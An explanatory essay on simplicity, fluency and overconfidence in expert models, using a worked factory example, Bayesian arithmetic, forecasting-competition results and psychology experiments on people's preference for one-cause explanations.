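# Why simple expert models persuade even when flawed, and how overconfidence in complex expert evidence arises

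## What is meant by a simple, a plausible and a flawed model?

A model is a set of assumptions that links data to a conclusion or a forecast. Examples include a doctor's diagnosis, an economist's account of inflation and an engineer's explanation of a cracked bridge. Most people who act on such models did not build them and could not rebuild them. Some trust a model because it is simple or clearly presented by an expert, others because it is elaborate. Philosophers, psychologists, economists and legal scholars have all studied these errors, often under different names, so this section uses a single example to define the terms.

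### One cause or two

Suppose a factory's output falls sharply in March. One expert blames a worn bearing in the main press. Based on records of similar presses, this fault has a 10% chance of occurring in any given month. A rival blames a bad batch of steel combined with a shortage of trained operators. Each of these had a 20% chance of happening, and neither made the other more likely. Assume that a worn bearing would certainly have caused the fall, and that the bad steel and the operator shortage would certainly have caused it together, but not separately.

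The 10% is a prior, which is the probability of a claim before taking the new evidence into account. The rival two-cause model requires two independent events, each with a probability of 20%, so its prior is 20% of 20%, or 4%. Fit is the probability that a model gives to the data actually observed, and here both models have a fit of 1. Statisticians call fit "likelihood". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* describes this term as unfortunate, and to most people it sounds like the probability of the model itself. The posterior is the probability of the claim after taking the new evidence into account.

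Bayes' rule connects these quantities, and it is easiest to use with odds. Kass and Raftery (1995), in *Bayes Factors*, a review written for statisticians, put it in one line:

posterior odds = Bayes factor × prior odds

The Bayes factor is the fit of one model divided by the fit of the other. For the factory it is 1 ÷ 1, so the posterior odds equal the prior odds of 10% to 4%, or 2.5 to 1 in favour of the bearing. If exactly one of the two accounts is true, the bearing has a posterior probability of 10/14, about 71%, and the rival's account has about 29%.

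The fall in output does not separate the two models, because both predicted it equally well. The bearing was already ahead by the same margin before March. That advantage depends on the probabilities, so counting causes is not enough to establish it. If a worn bearing would cause so large a fall only one time in five, the Bayes factor drops to 0.2 and the odds become 2 to 4, against the expert. If a bad batch of steel tends to drive operators away, so that a shortage follows it 60% of the time, the two-cause model has a prior of 12% and becomes more probable than the bearing, though it still has two causes.

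### Simple in content, easy to follow

The expert's model is simpler than the rival's in the sense of parsimony, or simplicity of content, which means having few causes, few assumptions, or few adjustable parameters (numbers the modeller can set to make the model match the data). Philosophers often use finer distinctions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simplicity* calls a theory elegant if it has few and concise principles, and parsimonious in a narrower sense if it postulates few kinds of things. Increasing one kind of simplicity can reduce the other. Astronomers who postulated Neptune before anyone could observe it added an object to the solar system but kept the laws of celestial mechanics uncomplicated. The broad sense of parsimony is enough for most questions about expert advice, but a model that an expert calls "simple" may be simpler in one respect because it is more complex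 in another.

Fluency, by contrast, is the ease with which a person reads or understands a message, whatever its content. *Fluency, prediction and motivation*, a paper on aesthetic judgement, explains that psychologists who study fluency also separate the ease of perceiving a stimulus from the ease of understanding its meaning. If the expert with the bearing delivers forty pages of unlabelled vibration charts while the rival draws two boxes and two arrows on a whiteboard, the more parsimonious model is much less fluent than the rival's.

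People easily confuse parsimony with ease of understanding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Simplicity* quotes a remark by the mathematician Henri Poincaré that people call a thing simple when their own habits make it easy for them to grasp. The confusion matters because ease of understanding affects belief by itself. The psychologist Schwarz (2023) reports that people are more likely to accept a statement as true when they find it easy to process, even when the ease comes from something incidental to the statement. Parsimony may at least make a model more likely to be true through the priors, as in the factory example, but a legible typeface cannot. The philosopher Elliott Sober makes the same distinction in his encyclopedia entry *Ockham's Razor* (Sober, 2026), where he argues that people finding simple theories beautiful and easy to understand does not show why simplicity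 should bear on whether a theory is true.

### Four ways to rate a model

When a manager says that the bearing explanation "makes sense", they could be reporting its subjective plausibility, which is how likely it seems to them, or making a claim about its probability, which is how well the evidence supports it. These differ if the manager feels 95% sure of the bearing when the priors and the data warrant 71%.

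Or the manager may mean only that the bearing would account for the fall. That is fit, and it is a weaker thing than it sounds, since the rival's model has exactly the same fit, and so would a story about sabotage in which the saboteur was certain to succeed. A model can account for every figure on the page and still be improbable because its prior was tiny. (Models flexible enough to accommodate almost any outcome pay a price in fit as well, because they spread their probability thinly.)

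The odds between two models also leave out any explanation that neither expert mentioned. Suppose that a miscounting meter, a late shipment and an unrecorded holiday would each have produced the same figures, and that their priors add up to 14%. The bearing still beats the two-cause model by 2.5 to 1, but its posterior is now 10/28, or 36%, assuming again that only one of the accounts can be true. The bearing is therefore probably wrong, even though it is the best single explanation available. Sober points out that arguments from parsimony in general can make one hypothesis more plausible relative to another without making it plausible in absolute terms.

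A model can be useful without being probable. If checking the bearing takes an hour and auditing the steel supplier takes a month, the manager should check the bearing first, even if the probability that the bearing is at fault is only 20%. Philosophers similarly distinguish between whether it is rational to believe a simpler theory and whether it is rational only to adopt it as a working theory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, these claims need different justifications. The statistician George Box's saying that all models are wrong but some are useful supports using a model but gives little reason to believe it.

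### When a model is flawed

Box's saying makes it tempting to treat every fault in a model as harmless approximation. Some faults are not.

A model is internally inconsistent when its assumptions conflict or when it uses different values for the same quantity. Suppose the expert assumes that the press stood idle for thirty hours in March to explain the lost output, but elsewhere in the same report assumes ten hours to explain the electricity bill. Both figures cannot be right, so the whole model, taken literally, has a probability of zero however well it fits the evidence, though either half may be right.

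An idealisation is a deliberate simplification. For example, the expert may treat all shifts as eight hours long, knowing that some run a little over. The assumption is false, but it need not conflict with the rest of the model, and the expert can check how much it changes the answer by using the true hours. An idealisation can sometimes make a model inconsistent. If the expert assumes equal shifts in one calculation and then blames part of the fall on a shortened night shift, the explanation relies on a difference that the calculation left out.

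Error in the data is different from both. If a meter misses every tenth pallet, even a coherent model will give a wrong answer, and correcting the answer requires a more accurate count.

These distinctions are harder to draw in practice. An expert whose two idle times conflict can say that one was rounded, and an outsider may be unable to tell whether the expert is fairly describing an idealisation or making an excuse. The important question is whether the conclusion still holds when the expert uses the same value throughout.

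### Three kinds of overconfidence

A flawed model does the most damage when someone is too sure of it. *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) distinguishes three things that researchers had all been calling "overconfidence". Overestimation is thinking one did better than one did, like a student who believes they got five out of ten quiz questions right when they got only three. Overplacement is ranking oneself too high against others, like a student who expects the top score when half the class did better. Overprecision is being more certain of a belief or estimate than its accuracy warrants.

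Researchers usually test for overprecision by asking people for a range that they are 90% sure contains a particular number, such as the length of the Nile. If people were well calibrated, meaning that their stated confidence matched how often they were right, their ranges would contain the true answer nine times in ten. In the studies that Moore and Healy cite, the ranges contained it less than half the time.

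Overestimation and overplacement depend on how hard the task is. On hard tasks people overestimate their own scores but think they did worse than others, and on easy tasks both errors reverse. Moore and Healy attribute this to limited information rather than vanity. Suppose someone expects to score five out of ten on a quiz, but it is surprisingly hard and they score two. They have only a rough sense of how it went, so they guess somewhere between two and five. They know even less about other people's scores, so their guess for others stays closer to five. They therefore overestimate their own score and still believe that others did better. Overprecision does not reverse in this way. Changing how researchers ask the question changes the amount of overprecision, but in Moore and Healy's review it did not produce the opposite error.

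Overprecision is also the kind of overconfidence that matters most directly for expert models. A listener deciding how far to rely on the bearing explanation needs to know whether the expert's "95% sure" is justified, not whether the expert overrates past successes or thinks little of the rival. Moore (2022), in *Overprecision is a property of thinking systems*, traces the error to neglect of the ways one could be wrong, as happened with the meter, the shipment and the holiday. Within-model uncertainty is what remains if the model's assumptions are true, for instance how many hours a worn bearing would stop the press. Across-model uncertainty comes from not knowing which model is right. An expert can carefully report within-model uncertainty while leaving out across-model uncertainty.

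The interval studies measure how certain people are about their own answers. Whether managers are similarly overconfident when they accept someone else's analysis is a separate empirical question.

### Why a layperson cannot just check

*Epistemic Dependence*, by the philosopher John Hardwig (1985), explains why a manager mostly cannot solve this problem by examining the model. A layperson who relies on an expert has not done the inquiry that would supply the evidence, is not competent to do it and perhaps never could be, cannot assess the merits of the expert's evidence, and may not even understand it. Hardwig's own example is relativity physics, which he believed even though, after a "desperate and losing struggle with freshman calculus," he could not read the books that support it.

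The manager can ask a second engineer about the first, but would still be relying on an expert. Hardwig concluded that it is often rational to defer to experts, and that a patient who distrusts a diagnosis should not read up a little and make a new one. His argument is strongest where experts agree. It helps the factory manager very little, because the two experts disagree and the manager cannot defer to both.

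Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, divides what experts say into esoteric statements, whose truth a novice cannot judge, and exoteric ones, which a novice may be able to check. Experts' arguments are mostly esoteric, so Goldman looks for indirect evidence for choosing between experts: how each handles the other's objections, how many other experts agree, their credentials and appraisals, interests that might bias them, and their track records. He concedes that quick, smooth replies are a doubtful sign, since a skilled debater or a well-coached witness can produce them without knowing more.

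Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, accepts that Goldman's list names the right things to look for, but argues that using it well takes expertise the novice lacks. For example, agreement among experts counts for more when they reached their views independently. But scientists properly depend on one another all the time, and only someone inside a field can tell when they do so too much. The problem may be worse in some fields. Nguyen's *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers* describes domains where novices have no test of expertise and no neighbouring field that could supply one. Levy seems right that Goldman's list cannot settle a close dispute for a true outsider, though an outsider can still recognise a track record of failed forecasts.

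Contradiction should be an exception to all this. The manager does not need to know which number is right, or anything about bearings, to see that the press cannot have been idle for both thirty hours and ten. So the first puzzle is why people go on believing a simple or clearly presented model when they know that its parts contradict each other. The second is why elaborate analyses often win more confidence than their accuracy warrants. Each added step could contain a mistake and is one more thing the listener cannot check, so it should make a sensible listener more cautious.

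## When is simplicity a good reason to believe a model?

Most philosophers believe that simpler theories are better, other things being equal, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. This preference is called Ockham's razor, after the medieval philosopher William of Ockham, who wrote that "plurality should not be posited without necessity." Philosophers agree much less about why simpler theories are better. Part of the case for simplicity is arithmetic and holds everywhere, while the rest depends on the data and the model's purpose.

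### Every added claim can be false

Two claims together are never more probable than either one alone. Every month with both bad steel and too few operators is also a month with bad steel, so the pair (4%) cannot be more common than bad steel (20%). This is the conjunction rule, and it holds even when the claims are related. If bad steel drives operators away, the pair rises to 12%, which is still below 20%. A long argument can therefore be improbable even when each of its assumptions is likely. If an analysis needs ten independent assumptions, each 90% likely to be true, the chance that all ten are true is only 35%.

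The rule applies only when one claim is the other plus something more, so comparing the worn bearing with the steel and the shortage required priors. The more probable claim may also explain less. "The steel was bad" is more probable than "the steel was bad and operators were short", but bad steel alone would not have caused the fall in output.

Sober's entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science separates a "razor of silence" from a "razor of denial". If a worn bearing is enough to explain the fall, an expert following the razor of silence says nothing about the steel, while one following the razor of denial says the steel was fine. The conjunction rule supports only the razor of silence, because "the bearing was worn and the steel was fine" is itself a conjunction. In the factory, denial is a good bet because steel is fine in 80% of months. If steel were bad in most months, denial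 would be a poor bet, even though it would still name only one cause.

The conjunction rule can even count against simplicity. In 1921 the statisticians Dorothy Wrinch and Harold Jeffreys proposed giving simpler equations higher prior probabilities. Karl Popper objected that simpler theories are often less probable. A straight line, for example, is a quadratic curve with zero bend. Whenever the straight-line theory is true, so is the quadratic theory, so the line cannot be more probable. A defender of Wrinch and Jeffreys can reply by comparing the line only with curves that bend. The conjunction rule then no longer applies, and the priors have to be set on other grounds.

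### The price of flexibility

Suppose someone tosses a coin ten times. In one model, the coin is fair. In a more flexible model, the coin has some fixed chance of landing heads, and every value from 0 to 100% is equally likely before the tosses (a uniform prior).

If the coin is fair, the probability of exactly five heads is 252/1,024, because 252 of the 1,024 possible sequences contain five heads. The unknown-bias model gives a probability of 1/11 to each of the eleven possible counts of heads, from zero to ten.

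| Heads in 10 tosses | Fit of the fair coin | Fit of the unknown bias | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 24.6% | 9.1% | 2.7 to 1 for the fair coin |
| 7 | 11.7% | 9.1% | 1.3 to 1 for the fair coin |
| 8 | 4.4% | 9.1% | 2.1 to 1 for the unknown bias |
| 9 | 1.0% | 9.1% | 9.3 to 1 for the unknown bias |

The flexible model can fit five heads, since one of the biases it allows is 50%. It does worse than the fair-coin model here because it could have fit two heads or ten heads equally well, and so it gave little probability to five. The fair-coin model concentrates its probability on the middle counts, so it does better than the flexible model at five heads and much worse at nine.

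The penalty comes from averaging. At nine heads the best single bias is 90%, which has a fit of 38.7%. But nobody knew the bias beforehand, and the average fit over all the biases is only 9.1%, or 0.23 of the best fit. According to *It's all in your head* (2026), a paper on the related idea of fine-tuning, Gull separated Bayesian fit into two factors in 1988, the best fit and this fraction, and the fraction is now called the Occam factor. Wrinch and Jeffreys had to build their preference for simplicity into the priors, but here it appears even if the two models start with equal priors.

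The size of the penalty depends on how much freedom the flexible model has. If its prior allowed only biases between 40% and 60%, five heads in ten tosses would favour the fair coin by just 1.07 to 1, even though the model would still have one adjustable parameter. A parameter whose range is already well known adds almost no penalty. Prior odds also matter. Someone who puts the odds that a coin from their pocket is fair at 1,000 to 1 should still put them at about 107 to 1 after nine heads in ten tosses.

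The same test applies to an expert's story. If the account of the March figures would have explained a rise in output just as well as a fall, the fall is weak evidence for the account.

### Fitting the noise

Statisticians who care about prediction have a different complaint about flexible models. Suppose the factory manager plots twelve months of output. A straight line will miss most of the points, but a polynomial (a sum of powers of the date) with twelve adjustable coefficients can pass through every one. Some of the variation comes from accidents, such as a sick operator or a late lorry, which will not repeat on the same schedule next year. The polynomial fits these accidents too, which is called overfitting, so its forecast for month thirteen may be absurd.

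In 1973 the statistician Hirotugu Akaike gave a formula for how well a model should predict new data. It amounts to the natural logarithm of the model's best fit minus the number of adjustable parameters. An extra parameter therefore improves the score only if it multiplies the best fit by more than about 2.7. At nine heads, letting the bias vary raises the best fit from 1% to 38.7%, a factor of about 40, so the extra parameter is justified. At seven heads it raises the fit from 11.7% to 26.7%, a factor of 2.3, which is not enough. In this example Akaike's method and the Bayesian one both switch to the flexible model at eight heads, but they can disagree, especially with large samples.

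Akaike's criterion estimates a model's predictive accuracy, not whether the model is true. It can favour a straight line even when everyone knows the real relationship is curved, because twelve data points may be too few to estimate the curve without also fitting the noise.

Sterkenburg (2026), in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, reaches a similar conclusion by another route. Suppose a program learns to recognise seabass from labelled photographs by choosing from a set of candidate rules. If the set contains a rule for every possible way of labelling the photographs, a perfect score on them is guaranteed and is no evidence of how well the chosen rule will label new ones. If the set is limited enough and the sample is large, the rule's error on the photographs is probably close to its error on new ones. To get that guarantee, an investigator has to give up some fit for simplicity.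 The argument does not assume that the truth is simple, but it does assume that the new cases come from the same source as the old ones.

All of this protects against noise, but McIntyre (2026) points out in *Parsimony and Overfitting* that it does nothing about systematic bias. For example, a meter that undercounts would bias both the straight line and the polynomial.

### Simple methods in forecasting

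Forecasting is a good place to test these ideas because forecasts can eventually be checked against what happened. Green and Armstrong (2015), in *Simple versus complex forecasting*, collected 97 comparisons from 32 papers. Simple methods were at least as accurate as complex ones in 81 of the comparisons. In the 25 papers that gave numbers, the complex methods had errors 27% larger on average.

These figures call for some caution. Green and Armstrong call their own assessments crude because the studies defined simplicity in different ways. They also decided for themselves which methods counted as simple, and they had expected simple methods to do somewhat better.

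In the review, a forecast is "simple" if the people using it can understand how it works, however many variables it has. One of the review's best examples is a model of US presidential elections that combines all 27 variables from nine established models and gives each the same weight. Its error was 48% lower than that of the typical model. Although it has many variables, it has very little room to overfit because nobody estimated the weights from past elections. The review is therefore better evidence for understandable methods with few adjustable numbers than for explanations with few causes.

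The accuracy advantage of simple methods has also shrunk. In the M competitions, a series of public forecasting contests, Green and Armstrong calculate that the simplest methods had 34% less error than the complex ones in the first contest (1982), 27% less in the second (1993) and barely 1% less in the third (2000). By the fifth contest, in which teams forecast Walmart's daily sales, the best complex methods were clearly ahead. *The M5 Accuracy competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2020) reports that the winning team beat the best simple benchmark by 22.4%. That benchmark was exponential smoothing, a running average that gives recent days more weight.

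Only 415 of the 5,507 teams (7.5%) beat the benchmark. At some point, 672 teams had submitted forecasts good enough to beat it, but many of them chose a different final entry. This looks like overfitting, and the organisers think misleading scores on earlier data were probably to blame. The top fifty teams improved on the benchmark by about 40% for total sales, but by only 3% for individual products, where the data are noisiest.

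*Foundation or Formula?* (Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory, 2026) also found mixed results when it tested TimesFM-3, a Google forecasting network with 330 million parameters, against older statistical methods on 7,200 artificial series that the network could not have seen before. The network's error was never more than 1.31 times that of the best method, while each older method's error was at least 2.2 times the best in at least one scenario. But when the data followed the seasonal pattern that one of the older methods assumes and covered at least four full cycles, that method was 21–24% more accurate than the network. A simple model seems to do best when its assumptions are right and there are enough data to estimate it, but a forecaster often cannot be sure of either.

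### Few parts or little freedom

The election model with 27 equal weights is simple in one sense and complex in another. Dubova, Chandramouli and colleagues (2025) distinguish these senses in *Is Ockham's razor losing its edge?*. A model is parsimonious by components if it has few meaningful parts, such as causes, variables or mechanisms. It is parsimonious by constraints if it has little flexibility, so that it can match only a few patterns of data.

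Models with more components are often more flexible, because adding a variable to a statistical model usually adds a number to adjust. But quantum electrodynamics, the physical theory of light and charged particles, has many components and still makes extremely precise predictions, while a formula with a single adjustable number can trace almost any pattern, including the outline of an elephant. The Bayesian penalty and the overfitting argument concern how tightly a model constrains its predictions. A listener who likes the bearing explanation because it has one cause is judging it by its components, as laypeople often do, and neither argument directly supports that preference.

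Dubova and colleagues also describe when complex models do better. A simple model does well only when its simplifying assumptions are roughly correct. Starting by assuming no effect is sensible for an untested drug, because most candidate drugs have none. But aspirin is known to act on the body in several ways, so a model that allows for many side effects is likely to predict better.

Leaving a variable out of a model can reverse its conclusion. In one example from Dubova and colleagues, LEGO sets for older children can seem more expensive, less expensive or no different in price, depending on whether the model includes the number and weight of the pieces. Climate scientists combine dozens of models rather than relying on one. But in other fields, including court decisions about reoffending, Dubova and colleagues find little evidence that complex models do better than models with a few well-chosen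 variables.

Dubova and colleagues' most surprising example concerns overfitting. Researchers generated data from a cubic curve, which has four coefficients, and fitted polynomials of increasing degree. The degree-20 polynomial predicted badly, as the standard account implies, but the degree-1,000 polynomial, with far more coefficients than data points, predicted well again. Statisticians call this pattern double descent. It probably occurs because many degree-1,000 curves pass through the data and the usual fitting procedures tend to pick a smooth one, which acts as a constraint that nobody wrote into the model. The argument about noise still holds, but the number of parameters is an unreliable measure of flexibility, and Dubova and colleagues say it is still unclear how well such models do in entirely new settings.

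### Truth, prediction or convenience

Philosophers disagree about whether simplicity is ever evidence of truth in its own right. Richard Swinburne holds that, other things being equal, the simplest hypothesis is more likely to be true than its rivals, and that this is a basic principle of reasoning that needs no support from experience. The economist Charles Manski, who quotes him in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026), objects that Swinburne's criterion is as imprecise as Ockham's because it leaves open what "simplicity" means. Roche (2018), in *The Perils of Parsimony*, argues that the more parsimonious theory is not in general more probable, even when other things are equal.

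Sober takes a position between these. According to Steel's (2016) review of Sober's book *Ockham's Razors*, Sober offers two reasons for preferring a simpler theory. Sometimes the simpler hypothesis makes the evidence more probable, and sometimes a simpler model can be expected to predict better. Neither reason assumes that simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true, and both depend on the facts of the case.

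Suppose two presses stop in the same hour. If a power cut would certainly stop both, the power-cut hypothesis has a fit of 1. If the presses fail independently, and each has a 1% chance of stopping in any hour, the fit is one in 10,000. The evidence then favours the single cause by 10,000 to 1. But if each press stands idle half the time anyway, the chance of both being idle is one in four, and the advantage falls to 4 to 1. Both cases compare one cause with two, so the advantage changes only because of how often the presses stop, which the manager can look up.

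Steel complains that Sober dismisses Kevin Kelly too quickly. Kelly defends Ockham's razor as an efficient way of finding the truth, roughly because inquirers who start with the simplest theory and add complications only when forced to will change their minds less often. Belot (2016), in *Sober as a Judge*, doubts that Sober can rely so heavily on Akaike's criterion performing well as data accumulate. Sterkenburg reports a consensus that such statistical methods do not explain, for example, why astronomers should have preferred Copernicus to Ptolemy.

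Sober's position seems the most useful for someone listening to an expert, because it requires the expert to justify treating a model's simplicity as a reason to believe it. The expert should be able to say whether the simple model makes the data more probable or predicts new cases better, and which facts about the case show this.

### Simple in whose language?

Simplicity also depends on how people describe things. A circle has a short equation when described by distance and direction from its centre, because the distance is constant, and a longer one when described by horizontal and vertical positions. The reverse is true for a straight line. Partly for this reason, *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) argues that a prior favouring simplicity also reflects background knowledge and choices of representation.

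The philosopher Nelson Goodman's new riddle of induction shows that how simple a theory looks can depend on the language used to state it. Call a thing "grue" if someone first examines it before 2050 and it is green, or if nobody does and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far has been both green and grue. "All emeralds are green" looks simpler than "all emeralds are grue", but only because English has a short word for green. Suppose a language instead had basic words for "grue" and "bleen", which is defined like "grue" but with the colors swapped. Its speakers would need to mention a date to define green. *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction* (2025) treats this riddle and the choice between scientific models as essentially the same problem. But it starts from the working assumption that concise theories are better and checks whether that assumption matches the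 choices scientists make, so it leaves open why conciseness should lead to truth.

Experts rarely talk about grue, but their choice of words can still make an explanation look simpler. The rival at the factory could call the bad steel and the operator shortage "a supply crisis", and the model would then have one cause instead of two, but its prior would still be 4%. Relabelling can change the number of causes without changing the probability of the events, so when an expert appeals to simplicity, the manager should ask what has to happen for the explanation to be true.

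### Simplicity and contradiction

In the abstract of the lecture *When is the simpler theory better?*, Sober describes Ockham's razor as the principle that a theory with fewer causes is better as long as it is compatible with what we observe. A model that contradicts itself is not compatible with any observation. The expert's report gives the press's idle time as both thirty hours and ten, so its simplicity is no reason to believe it.

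The report is also less simple than it looks. The expert states one idle time but uses two, choosing whichever suits each calculation. The same freedom made the unknown-bias coin lose its lead at five heads, but here the model has not been penalized for it. If the expert uses thirty hours throughout, the model no longer matches the electricity bill. If the expert says that the press kept drawing power for twenty of its thirty idle hours, the contradiction disappears, but the model now contains an extra claim. The conjunction rule applies to that claim, and the manager can check it against the meter readings.

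## How far do people overrate simple explanations?

A manager who prefers the worn bearing because it is a single cause may be right, since prior probabilities sometimes favour one cause over two. To test whether people overrate simplicity, psychologists need to control the probabilities, so much of the research uses invented diseases on invented planets. In the best-known experiments, when a one-cause and a two-cause explanation were equally probable, people treated the one-cause explanation as about four times as probable. The size of the error depends heavily on the task, and in some tasks people prefer the more complicated explanation.

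### The alien with two symptoms

Lombrozo (2007), in *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation*, asked students to pick the most satisfying explanation for the symptoms of an alien called Treda, who has purple spots and sore minttels. Minttels do not exist, so students could not rely on medical knowledge. Tritchet's syndrome always causes both symptoms. Morad's disease causes only the sore minttels, a Humel infection causes only the spots, and nothing else causes either. When Lombrozo did not tell students how common the diseases were, 96% chose Tritchet's syndrome.

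Choosing Tritchet's syndrome is sensible, because one disease is more probable than two if the three diseases are equally rare and occur independently. Of the students who chose it, 39% gave a reason based on probability, another 39% said that one disease was enough to account for the symptoms, and only 17% mentioned simplicity. The result could therefore reflect a reasonable guess about frequencies.

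To rule that out, Lombrozo told another 144 students how many of the planet's 750 aliens had each disease. Tritchet's syndrome always affected 50 of them, while the numbers for the other two diseases differed across eight groups of 18 students. At the extreme, one group was told that 610 aliens had Morad's disease and 620 had a Humel infection. If the diseases are independent, about 504 aliens have both, so the pair is about ten times as common as Tritchet's syndrome.

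Overall, 71% of the students chose the single disease. The table shows five of the eight groups. The middle column gives the probability of the single disease if exactly one of the two explanations is true.

| Odds of one disease against two | Probability of one disease | Students who chose one disease |
|---|---|---|
| 15 to 1 | 94% | 94% |
| 9 to 10 | 47% | 89% |
| 2 to 3 | 40% | 61% |
| 1 to 2 | 33% | 67% |
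| 1 to 10 | 9% | 39% |

Fewer students chose the single disease as it became less probable, so they did take the frequencies into account. But when having two diseases was ten times as likely as having the single disease, seven of the eighteen students still chose the single disease. Poor arithmetic does not obviously explain this, because 69% of the students correctly worked out the probability of two things happening together in a separate problem, and those who did were not reliably more likely to choose the two diseases.

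### A head start of four to one

Lombrozo summarised the bias in a single number by fitting a logistic regression, a curve that relates the odds of a choice to some other quantity. Here that quantity was the probability ratio, meaning the probability of the single disease divided by the probability of the pair:

log(odds of choosing one disease) = a + b × log(probability ratio)

If the students' choices had matched the probabilities, so that 33% of them chose the single disease when its probability was 33%, a would be 0 and b would be 1. A b below 1 would mean that students gave the frequencies too little weight, and an a above 0 would mean that they favoured the single disease by the same factor whatever the frequencies.

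Lombrozo estimated b at 0.8, not reliably different from 1, and a at 1.31. When the two explanations are equally probable, the logarithm of the ratio is zero and only a remains. The odds of choosing the single disease are then e^1.31, or 3.7 to 1, which is a probability of 3.7/4.7, or 79%. Lombrozo rounds the odds to 4 to 1.

The students behaved as if they had started with prior odds of about 4 to 1 in favour of one disease and then applied Bayes' rule, multiplying by the odds that the frequencies implied. When the frequencies implied odds of 1 to 2, this gives 4 × ½, or 2 to 1. That is a probability of 67%, which matches the share of students who chose the single disease. The estimate of 4 is rough because there were only 144 students, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 2.3 to 6.

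The 79% is for the whole group, so every student may have had a moderate bias, or some may have ignored the frequencies while others calculated correctly. The benchmark is also lenient, because a student who always picked the more probable explanation would never choose the single disease when the odds were against it. However, 17 students may have misread the statement that a disease never causes a symptom as meaning that it prevents the symptom. Excluding them lowers the figure only to 76%.

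### Remembering the favoured cause

In Lombrozo's third experiment, 108 students saw slides instead of being given numbers for how common each disease was. For each disease, the slides showed the test results of 75 aliens, and each slide lasted two seconds. The students chose an explanation for Treda's symptoms and then estimated how common each disease was. The bias was somewhat weaker this time, equivalent to a prior of 68%.

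The single disease affected 5 of the 75 aliens, about 7%. When the odds were 1 to 2 against it, students who had chosen two diseases estimated its frequency at 8% on average, and students who had chosen the single disease estimated it at 19%. At odds of 1 to 10, the estimates were 10% and 29%. The two groups' estimates for the other diseases did not differ reliably, so those who chose the single disease were not simply worse at judging frequencies.

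These comparisons rest on very few people. Only about eleven students chose the single disease at 1 to 10, and the gap in that group is statistically reliable only when combined with the gap at 1 to 2. Misjudging the frequency might also have led students to choose the single disease, rather than the reverse. Lombrozo thought this unlikely, because the inflated estimates appeared only where the single disease was improbable. Pacer and Lombrozo, in *Ockham's Razor Cuts to the Root*, later varied whether people explained or estimated first, and again found that committing to a simpler but less likely explanation distorted memory.

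If the same thing happens outside the laboratory, a wrong explanation could become hard to correct. A manager who accepts the bearing explanation may come to remember bearings failing more often than the maintenance records show, and then treat that memory as further evidence.

Pacer and Lombrozo also found that people prefer explanations with fewer unexplained causes. Suppose a patient is tired and losing weight because of insomnia and a poor appetite. These could have arisen separately, or depression could have caused both. The depression account names three conditions instead of two, but leaves only one unexplained. The rival at the factory could therefore make the bad steel and the operator shortage a more appealing explanation by blaming both on a shortage of cash. That would add a claim to the model, but if the cash shortage really did cause both problems, it would also make them more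 likely to occur together.

### When someone else does the multiplication

In Lombrozo's fourth experiment, the odds favored the two-disease explanation by 3 to 2. One group of students also learned that about 73 aliens had both of the relevant diseases, compared with 50 who had the single one. In this group, 17% chose the single disease, against 61% of the students who saw the same frequencies in the second experiment without the combined figure. Lombrozo asked another group, also without the combined figure, for the most likely explanation instead of the most satisfying one. Of these students, 46% chose the single disease, which was not reliably different from 61%.

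Giving people the combined figure therefore did more than telling them to think about likelihood. People seem to rely on simplicity when they would otherwise have to combine probabilities in their heads. Shimojo, Miwa and Terai (2020) found something similar in *How Does Explanatory Virtue Determine Probability Estimation?* When they told 221 Japanese undergraduates the probability of each pair of diseases, the number of diseases had no reliable effect on how probable the students thought a diagnosis was. In a second experiment, however, they taught students about the structure of explanations, and simplicity began to matter.

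Giving people the relevant probabilities does not always remove their bias toward simple explanations. Vrantsidis and Lombrozo (2022), in *Simplicity as a Cue to Probability*, asked 233 people to estimate the prior and the fit of each explanation, then gave those estimates to another 233 people as facts. After adjusting for priors and fits, the first group rated the simpler explanation 28 points more probable on a 100-point scale, and the second group rated it 13 points more probable. The gap in ratings of how satisfying the explanations were fell only from 28 points to 24. People apparently like simple explanations partly for reasons unrelated to probability.

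These results also complicate Lombrozo's description of the bias as a prior. The first group gave the single disease an average prior of 33% and the pair 23%, and they thought the single disease more likely to produce the symptoms. But these estimates accounted for only about a quarter of their preference for the simpler explanation. The figure of 4 to 1 probably measures the size of the bias in one task, rather than a belief people hold before they see any evidence.

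### Ignoring the causes that are absent

In three studies with 982 participants, Vrantsidis and Lombrozo's *Inside Ockham's Razor* tested one possible reason people make this mistake even when they have the frequencies. Suppose an antique clock runs slow and skips hours. Misplaced spring-plugs always cause both problems, worn gears always cause slow running, and a winding malfunction always causes skipped hours. "Misplaced spring-plugs" could mean that the plugs are misplaced, whatever the state of the gears and the winding, or that the plugs are misplaced and nothing else is wrong. Following Sober, Vrantsidis and Lombrozo call the first reading agnostic and the second atheist, matching his razors of silence and denial.

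When faults are rare, the single fault is clearly more probable on both readings. Suppose each of the three faults is present in 20% of clocks, independently of the others. On the agnostic reading, misplaced plugs have a prior of 20%, and the other two faults together have a prior of 4%. On the atheist reading, "plugs only" requires the plugs to be misplaced and both other faults to be absent, so its prior is 20% × 80% × 80%, or 12.8%. The rival explanation requires both other faults to be present and the plugs to be in place, so its prior is 20% × 20% × 80%, or 3.2%.

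If each fault is present in 80% of clocks, the readings disagree.

| How common each fault is | Reading | Plugs | Gears and winding | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Agnostic | 20% | 4% | 5 to 1 for the plugs |
| 20% | Atheist | 12.8% | 3.2% | 4 to 1 for the plugs |
| 80% | Agnostic | 80% | 64% | 5 to 4 for the plugs |
| 80% | Atheist | 3.2% | 12.8% | 4 to 1 for gears and winding |

The odds reverse in the last row because sound parts are now rarer than faulty ones, and "plugs only" needs two sound parts while the rival needs only one. The odds in the table are also the posterior odds, because every fault always produces its effects.

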